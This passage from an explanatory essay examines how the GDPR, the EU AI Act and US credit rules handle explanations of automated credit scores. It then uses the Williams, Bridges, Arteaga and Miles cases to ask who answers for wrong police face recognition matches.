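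Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, since people have no right to the algorithm. The Viennese court pointed out that if only the judge sees the details, the person who has to contest the decision still doesn't know them. (Defendants in criminal cases can face the same problem with face recognition software.) However, a judge or regulator can at least compare the company's explanation with its records, which CK could not do.

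### Putting the ruling into practice

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade association for financial services that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough. It said companies had to explain the individual case and could face fines if they didn't. According to a decision published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), a company that calculated a "RiskIndicator" had given the person concerned no meaningful information about the logic behind it, and had also breached the right not to be subject to automated decisions.

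Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a bad score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. A lower court thought this possibility entitled him to an explanation. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that the score had led to any actual decision about him.

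This fits the wording of the GDPR, but it can make the right to an explanation hard to use. A shop that offers a customer only payment in advance might not say that a score was the reason, and the customer would need to know that before they could claim an explanation.

### What would have changed the answer

The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data closely resembles a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. Generating counterfactual X-rays took a pair of neural networks, but for a table of personal data, changing a number and running the system again can be enough.

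Suppose a phone company calculates a score as

300 + 0.1 × monthly income in euros − 40 × missed payments,

and accepts anyone who reaches 450. An applicant who earns €1,800 and has missed one payment gets 300 + 180 − 40 = 440 points.

| Case | Income | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | €1,800 | 1 | 440 | Refused |
| Higher income | €1,900 | 1 | 450 | Accepted |
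| No missed payment | €1,800 | 0 | 480 | Accepted |
| Higher income, another missed payment | €1,900 | 2 | 410 | Refused |

The company could say, "You would have been accepted with an income of €1,900, or with no missed payments." This explanation is short and true, and it needs no mathematics. The applicant learns how close the decision was and what to aim for. If the company's records wrongly show missed payments, the applicant can also use the explanation to contest the refusal.

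To find counterfactuals automatically, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell search for altered data *x*′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where *f* is the model, *y*′ is the score to be reached and *d* measures how far *x*′ is from the person's real data *x*. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Distances need a common scale, since one euro and one missed payment are not comparable. The proposed solution is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If the typical variation is €500 for income and one for missed payments, the extra €100 counts as 0.2 and the missed payment as 1, so the program would report the income.

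This is the less useful of the two for an applicant with a wrongly recorded payment. A change can also be hard even when the distance is small, because nobody can undo a payment they really missed, and a €100 raise may be out of reach.

The explanation also leaves out most of the rule. A company that accepted everyone who either earned €1,900 or had no missed payments could give the same explanation. That company would accept an applicant who got a raise to €1,900 but then missed a second payment, although the same applicant would be refused under the real rule (last row of the table). The applicant cannot tell which rule applies, how long a missed payment stays on record or whether the pass mark is reasonable.

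The company chooses which changes to report. CK's data may have included her sex and address. If she learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could do little about it, but she would have a much better argument that the decision was unfair. To avoid that argument, the company could report only a change in income. The duty to say which data the system used makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

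Counterfactuals can also give away more than a company intends. Solving the made-up rule for income shows that an applicant passes with at least

€1,500 + €400 × missed payments.

If our applicant learns that the threshold is €1,900, and a friend with no missed payments learns that it is €1,500, they can work out that each missed payment raises the threshold by €400 a month. If they also know that the rule is linear and uses only these two features, they can predict every decision. Working out a system with hundreds of features would take far more comparisons, so trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing many counterfactuals than to disclosing one.

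### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons long before the GDPR. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually pick up to four reasons, such as card balances too high compared with credit limits, from a standard list.

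Applicants don't have to prove that a machine made the decision, which avoids the difficulty in the Austrian mail-order case. But the reasons they receive need not include how much would have to change for them to be accepted. Our applicant might read "income insufficient" and "missed payment" without learning that another €100 of income would have been enough.

The order of the reasons can be arbitrary too. Compared with someone who earns €2,500 and has never missed a payment, the applicant loses 70 points for income and 40 for the missed payment, so income is the main reason. Compared with someone who earns €2,000, the applicant loses only 20 points for income, so the missed payment is the main reason. SHAP values likewise depend on a comparison with typical people.

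### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and biometric identification. The Act calls those who supply a system providers and those who use it deployers. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Three articles in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, are relevant here.

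| Article | Who benefits | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers | A system transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 14 | People who oversee the system | Means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | Same as Article 13 |
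| 86 | People affected by a decision | An explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so it does not require every system to have that ability. Article 14 calls for interpretation tools to be taken into account and for overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Researchers have found in experiments that explanations can increase such overreliance, so providing these tools may work against the aim of preventing it.

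Unlike the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI's output. If a loan officer reads a score, considers it and refuses the loan, the decision may not be "solely" automated, but Article 86 could still apply. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would turn to the GDPR first.

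Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Medical devices generally count as high-risk by a different route, as regulated products. If a diagnostic device missed a patient's melanoma, the patient would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Annex III does, however, include emergency triage systems. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls the right to an explanation the Act's only right for affected people, although they can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

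Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define and regulate the high-risk systems it concerns do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date and lists later dates for high-risk systems.

Two law firm guides to the amendment, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), tie the later dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Cuatrecasas does not discuss Article 86, but the article is in another chapter, so on this reading its date has not changed. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives the date as August 2026.

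Two provisions of the Act make it doubtful that people can use the right already. Annex III lists the systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which does not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly after then. This covers every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026. Read literally, the rule leaves Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, and exempts unchanged older systems after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

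A court might decide otherwise, since legislators changed many other dates but not this one. But someone refused credit today would be unwise to rely on Article 86 if they have a claim under the GDPR.

### Whether any method meets the legal standard

The Court of Justice requires an explanation that is both faithful and easy to follow. Methods for explaining black boxes have trouble combining the two. A list of SHAP values would show CK which data contributed most to her score, under one method of dividing the score among them. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such values may not reveal whether a higher income would help or hurt her. A language model could write her a clear letter, but nothing would ensure that the letter described how her score was calculated.

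A counterfactual is more faithful, because the company gets it by running the real system. It also makes a claim that could be proved false, which Lipton wanted from any explanation meant to support an appeal. But only someone with access to the system can test it, and it describes one or two results instead of the procedure behind them. The Court of Justice left the Viennese court to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough for CK.

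A simple scoring rule comes closest to the standard. The company could write: "You start with 300 points, gain 10 for every €100 of monthly income and lose 40 for every missed payment. You had 440 points and needed 450." The applicant can check the calculation with pen and paper. It reveals the whole formula, but the court objected to complex formulas that people cannot understand, and this one is simple. The company may still regard it as a trade secret.

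No comparable letter exists for a network with millions of weights. The GDPR does not forbid a company to use such a network for credit decisions, but the company must explain those decisions however complex the network is, and takes the risk that it cannot. This gives lenders a legal reason to prefer the interpretable models that Rudin recommends. The AI Act may eventually clarify the technical requirements. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

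CK faced what Burrell calls secrecy, along with two ratings that contradicted each other. Her problem was not mainly technical. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used a neural network, and the expert thought that a formula and a few tables would make her score understandable. An explanation method describes whichever rating a company applies it to, so finding out which one the phone operator received requires a record of what Dun & Bradstreet sent and an authority that can demand to see it.

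## Police face recognition: who answers for an opaque match

Police use face recognition software to identify people in surveillance footage. When a wrong match leads to an arrest, several people and companies may have contributed to the mistake, and the arrested person may not know that police used the software.

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) describes how a face recognition search works. The software finds the face in the submitted picture, called the probe image, and turns it into a template, which is a list of numbers describing its features. It compares this template with the template of every face on file and gives each pair a similarity score. Some systems return only faces that score above a threshold, while others return a fixed number of faces whatever their scores. No single score means "match" for every algorithm, and a score is not the probability that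 two pictures show the same person.

### Ten false matches in a million

Suppose police search a million faces with software that wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. The search returns about

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

false matches. If the culprit is on file and the software finds them, the list has about eleven names, and each has roughly a 9% chance of being the right one before police consider other evidence. If the culprit is not on file, every name is wrong. With only 1,000 faces on file, the same software would produce a false match in about one search out of a hundred. With 49 million, it would produce an average of 490 per search.

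Police often show a witness the candidate's photograph among photographs of other people. If the witness picks the candidate, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose someone who resembles the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time, an innocent suspect with no special resemblance 5% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. Suppose also that the odds that the candidate is the culprit are 1 to 10 before the witness chooses. If an innocent candidate would have no special resemblance, the witness's choice multiplies the odds by 80/5 = 16, raising the probability of guilt to 62%. If an innocent candidate would be a lookalike, it multiplies the odds by only 80/40 = 2, raising the probability to 17%.

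To decide how much weight to give a match, police need the error rate for pictures of similar quality, the size of the database and the full list of candidates. A heat map of the matched face provides none of these. It could expose some errors, such as a score that depended on the shadow of a cap. But even a map that correctly shows the score depended on the eyes and nose could look much the same for the culprit and for a lookalike.

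### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. In March 2019 the city's police sent three stills from the surveillance video to the Michigan State Police. An analyst there ran one still through two algorithms, which searched about 49 million pictures, and through a separate FBI system. Each of the two algorithms returned 243 candidates, as it always does when it returns any. The photograph from Robert Williams's expired driving licence came ninth on one list.

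King, whom Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, found several reasons to doubt the match:

- The other algorithm searched the same pictures and did not list Williams at all.
- Williams's current licence photograph was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it.
- The FBI system returned nobody.
- The analyst had rated the probe image "poor" and recorded that the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jaw, among other features, were obstructed or not visible.

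Nobody needed to understand the inside of a neural network to see any of this.

The analyst chose Williams from the list by eye, and a supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it. Detroit's crime intelligence unit forwarded the name to the detective without comparing the pictures. In July, police showed six photographs to a representative of the shop's security contractor, who picked Williams. The representative had seen the thief only on the same video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, and four days later the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video.

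Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective.

| Who | What they knew or could check | What they decided | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| State police analyst and supervisor | Search results and image quality | To pass on Williams's name as a lead | Not sued in this case |
| Detective | The lead and the video | To request an arrest warrant | Sued; claims dismissed under the settlement |
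| Security contractor's representative | The video | To identify Williams | Not sued in this case |
| Software companies | How their algorithms worked | What the algorithms counted as similar | Not sued in this case |
| City of Detroit | How its police worked | What rules and training to provide | Paid Williams and changed its rules |

Detroit paid $300,000 to settle the case, according to White (2024) in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), contains no admission of liability. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the main allegations. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises these as claims that the detective misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant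 application, and that the city had no face recognition policy and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing the technology.

Under the new rules, Detroit police need independent evidence beyond a face match and a witness's identification to make an arrest. They may use face recognition only for violent crimes and serious home invasions, so they could no longer request a search over stolen watches.

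### A police force that had not checked for bias

South Wales Police used live face recognition to compare people who walked past its cameras with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had scanned him twice, challenged this in court. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London ruled largely in his favour.

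One of his arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. The force did not know which faces the supplier had used to train the software. A manager at the supplier testified that the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The court said this refusal might be understandable, but held that the force still had its own "non-delegable" duty to find out.

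A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and seen no bias. People he classed as white north European accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. The court found his review insufficient because nobody knew how many people of each group had walked past without setting off an alert. For example, if 98 of 9,900 white people and two of 100 Black people set off false alerts, white people would account for 98% of the false alerts, but the error rate would be about 1% for them and 2% for Black people.

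The force also relied on a "human failsafe", since officers check every alert before anyone acts on it. The court replied that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. More importantly, checking individual alerts does not show whether the software is biased.

The judges held the force responsible for never having tried to find out whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was. This is a useful precedent because a public body can't excuse its ignorance by citing a supplier's secrecy. However, the only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that no other was needed.

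### What a defendant may learn

Unlike Bridges, who could challenge a policy without facing any charge, Francisco Arteaga was in jail, accused of an armed robbery in New Jersey in 2019. A state intelligence centre had searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent their footage to the New York police, who named Arteaga as a "possible match", and two shop employees picked out his photograph.

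His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, any edits to the probe image, the list of candidates, details of the database and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, the match report and the top candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the software had only provided a photograph and that the arrest was based on the witnesses' identifications.

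In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed this decision. If the software had picked the wrong man, the photographs shown to the witnesses did not include the robber. The missing items could therefore help Arteaga challenge the identifications, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect.

Arteaga never received the details of the search. Prosecutors said they could not provide them, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty, saying he wanted to get home to his children. Because he pleaded guilty, no court tested how reliable the match was.

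In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), New Jersey's highest court narrowed the ruling. Police investigating a murder had run a man's Instagram photograph through face recognition and reported a "positive match" for Miles, although one of two searches ranked him eighth out of ten. The court held that defendants do not automatically get Arteaga's thirteen items. Prosecutors must identify the software, its version, its operator and the database, and show how police used it, including the probe image, any edits and the resulting matches. The court expects this to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. To see source code or other trade secrets, a defendant must show a particular need. Miles's lawyer told the judges that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

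This is a sensible order of priorities, since the list of candidates is better evidence of a match's strength than thousands of lines of code. Some doubt remains about which error rates are covered. The court included "publicly available documentation" of them, but a company may have more relevant test results that it has never published and regards as proprietary.

Defendants can request these things only if they know about the search. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* describes Williams as unusual because he was able to find out that a false match had led to his arrest. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) interprets the *Miles* ruling as requiring prosecutors to disclose any use of the technology in a criminal investigation.

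### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from data cannot fully predict its behaviour, so in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible for the results.

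Face recognition is a poor example of such a gap, because anyone who knew the size of the database could have predicted that the search would return many innocent people, even if nobody could have predicted that Robert Williams would be one of them. A driver who speeds through a town is likewise responsible for hitting someone, even without knowing in advance who it would be. Responsibility was hard to assign in Detroit because so many people had each done a small part of the work. This is known as the problem of many hands, which Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, list among the barriers to accountability for AI.

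Matthias's argument is stronger when everyone has been careful. A force may have tested its software, an analyst may have doubted the match, and a detective may have found independent evidence that turns out to be misleading. An innocent person may still spend a night in jail, and it would be hard to blame anyone.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in 2021 that blame is only part of the problem. They distinguished gaps in culpability, moral accountability to other people, public accountability to citizens and institutions, and active responsibility for preventing harm. In the careful case, nobody is culpable, but the police can still explain themselves to the person they arrested and to the public. In *Bridges*, the force failed in its active responsibility because it had not looked for a harm it had a duty to prevent.

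Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as the remedy. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out its two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and at least one person involved must understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. The Williams case was weak on the second condition. The analyst knew how poor the image was but did not decide on the arrest, and the detective who requested the warrant allegedly had no training in the technology's risks.

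### Owing someone an answer

Responsibility as answerability means owing other people reasons for one's actions. Baum and colleagues defend a strict version, in which people can owe an answer without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. They developed it for AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, but it also fits a search tool. A police chief decides which database officers may search and what they may do with the results, and so owes an innocent person an explanation even if every officer followed the rules.

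Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that explainability matters because a responsible person is answerable to someone else, who may demand reasons. On this view, people have to give the explanation, and they need to understand the software only well enough to answer properly.

How far that is depends on the question. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Williams at first wanted an apology and a change of policy, neither of which requires a technical explanation. Answering "Why did you arrest me?" requires the search record and the detective's reasons. Some account of the model is needed to answer "Why did the software pick me?", although the answer may be only that two faces look alike in a blurred picture. Coeckelbergh's argument therefore supports explaining models in some cases, but it more directly supports making the police explain their own conduct.

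A duty to answer has little value if nobody can enforce it. Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability adds enforcement. An actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a similar sequence of information, debate and judgement, which can be applied to the three cases.

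| Case | Information | Debate | Judgement and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | The supplier withheld details of its training data | Judges weighed evidence from both sides | Declaration that the force had acted unlawfully |
| Arteaga | Prosecutors supplied two of thirteen items | Judges ordered the rest, but prosecutors said they could not supply it | Guilty plea before any further disclosure |
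| Williams | The lawsuit brought out the search records | Lawyers questioned police employees under oath | Payment and new rules, with no admission of liability |

Arteaga had a forum willing to ask the right questions, but the information was in another state. Bovens's definition makes it easy to see where the process broke down, but it does not determine who should have to appear before the forum. State police employees testified in Williams's lawsuit, but he had sued neither their agency nor the software companies.

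### Sceptics about explicability

Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors have long prescribed effective drugs without knowing how they work, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often been wrong. If face recognition has passed good tests, a court may not need to know how it compares faces.

This is a strong argument against requiring a heat map, but it doesn't justify police keeping their software secret. Doctors can learn little from a drug trial about patients unlike those in the trial, and police would learn little from a test on clear passport photographs about matching a man in a baseball cap filmed from an angle. King argues that each algorithm needs its own evaluation before anyone can know how far to trust its scores in given circumstances. London's standard therefore requires the error rates that Arteaga's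 lawyers requested. Even if police disclosed them, those rates would describe performance over many searches and couldn't establish whether the one match a defendant has to contest is correct.

Scott Robbins, also writing in 2019, argues that it is a mistake to require algorithms to be explicable, because decisions are what need justifying. In his view, many uses of AI need no explanation. Where a decision does need one, people must know which considerations may justify it, and if they know that, they may not need an opaque model. Detroit's new rules fit this view well, because they treat a match as a tip and require police to justify the arrest by other means.

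The trial judge in Arteaga's case reasoned in much the same way, treating the match as only a tip and the witnesses' identifications as the justification. The appeal court's answer shows that a tip can affect the evidence police gather afterwards, for example when witnesses choose from photographs that include a lookalike. Robbins's argument therefore works only if the later evidence is independent of the match.

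Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" is vague and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as preventing discrimination, which they can often achieve more directly. *Bridges* supports this. An expert witness for Bridges said that a proper evaluation would have to examine the make-up of the training data. But unbalanced training data are only a possible cause of bias, whereas testing the software on enough faces from each group would measure the bias itself. Somebody has to think of such a test, though, and an explanation sometimes suggests one that nobody had considered, as the heat map of the horse photograph did.

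The three sceptics are right that a wrongly arrested person usually needs something else more than an explanation of the model, but none of their arguments justifies withholding test results or search records.

### Whether explanations shift the blame

Mike Duggan, then Detroit's mayor, blamed Williams's arrest on poor policing, according to WDET's *Duggan Defends Facial Recognition Tech After Detroit Police Misidentify Black Man*. He compared giving up the technology to giving up DNA evidence because a detective and a prosecutor had mishandled it. Policing was partly to blame. Williams's lawyers claimed in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that basic checks would have shown he was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft. But Duggan's explanation blames only the people who acted on the match and leaves out whoever set up a system that returns 243 names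 however weak the resemblance.

Explanations could make this worse. If the supervisor who approved the match in four minutes had also seen a heat map, the police could later have said that a trained person had examined the software's reasons and agreed with them. The supervisor would have looked more responsible, even though the map might have given no grounds for rejecting a lookalike. In some experiments, explanations have also made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

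Blaming the person who signs off on a false match is fairer if they had a real chance to notice the mistake. A supervisor has that chance if they can see that the candidate came ninth on one list, was missing from another and had a newer photograph that the software did not return. Police forces could measure how much each kind of information helps by giving examiners a mix of true and false matches and counting how many false ones they reject with it.

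Requiring more people to approve a match may help less than it seems to. Detroit now requires two examiners and a supervisor to approve every lead. If each would wrongly approve 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of them. But all three look at the same poor picture and the same lookalike, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, they would still approve 30% of false matches, and three people would share the blame instead of one.

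### Audits, documentation and logs

Several other kinds of record can support accountability, and they answer different questions.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the software | Error rates for different groups and image qualities | An average does not settle an individual case |
| Supplier's documentation | Training data, intended uses and known limits | The supplier chooses what to include |
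| Search log | What police submitted, what came back and who approved it | Useless if police do not keep it or hand it over |
| Heat map | Which parts of a face affected the score | Does not show how many other people look as similar |

Documentation is the easiest of these to produce without changing anything. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, warn that organisations can use formal ethical frameworks to appear responsible while their practices stay the same. They also argue that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP may satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to the people affected.

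Nguyen and colleagues suggest recording the explanations a language model generates for its actions. They accept that these explanations may not be faithful, but argue that accountability has always relied on the account an actor gives, since nobody can observe their inner processes. This is a risky standard for criminal evidence. A court can cross-examine a detective and check their account against other records, but a fluent explanation that cites matching cheekbones might persuade a jury without describing how the software calculated its score.

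Logs are more useful for contesting a single match, and Detroit's new rules show what a good one contains. A report on each lead must include the original probe image, any edits to it and anything that might make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face. It must also give the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. From that number, a reader could have noticed that the software had missed Williams's current licence. The rules do not list the candidate's rank or score among the required items, which is a serious omission. Police must attach the report to any request for a warrant, so a magistrate can see how weak a lead is before signing.

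Police can also use old logs to look for earlier mistakes. The settlement required Detroit police to examine every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead, using a log that began in February 2017. If they found a case with no independent evidence, they had to tell the prosecutor, who could pass the information to the defence (ACLU, 2024). The federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

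No such arrangement covers searches that involve more than one agency. In the *Miles* case, the New Jersey State Police wrote that they had no record of any request, and it remained unclear where the search results had come from. The state's Supreme Court has ordered prosecutors to find out. If they cannot, the trial judge will have to decide what the defendant should get in place of that information.
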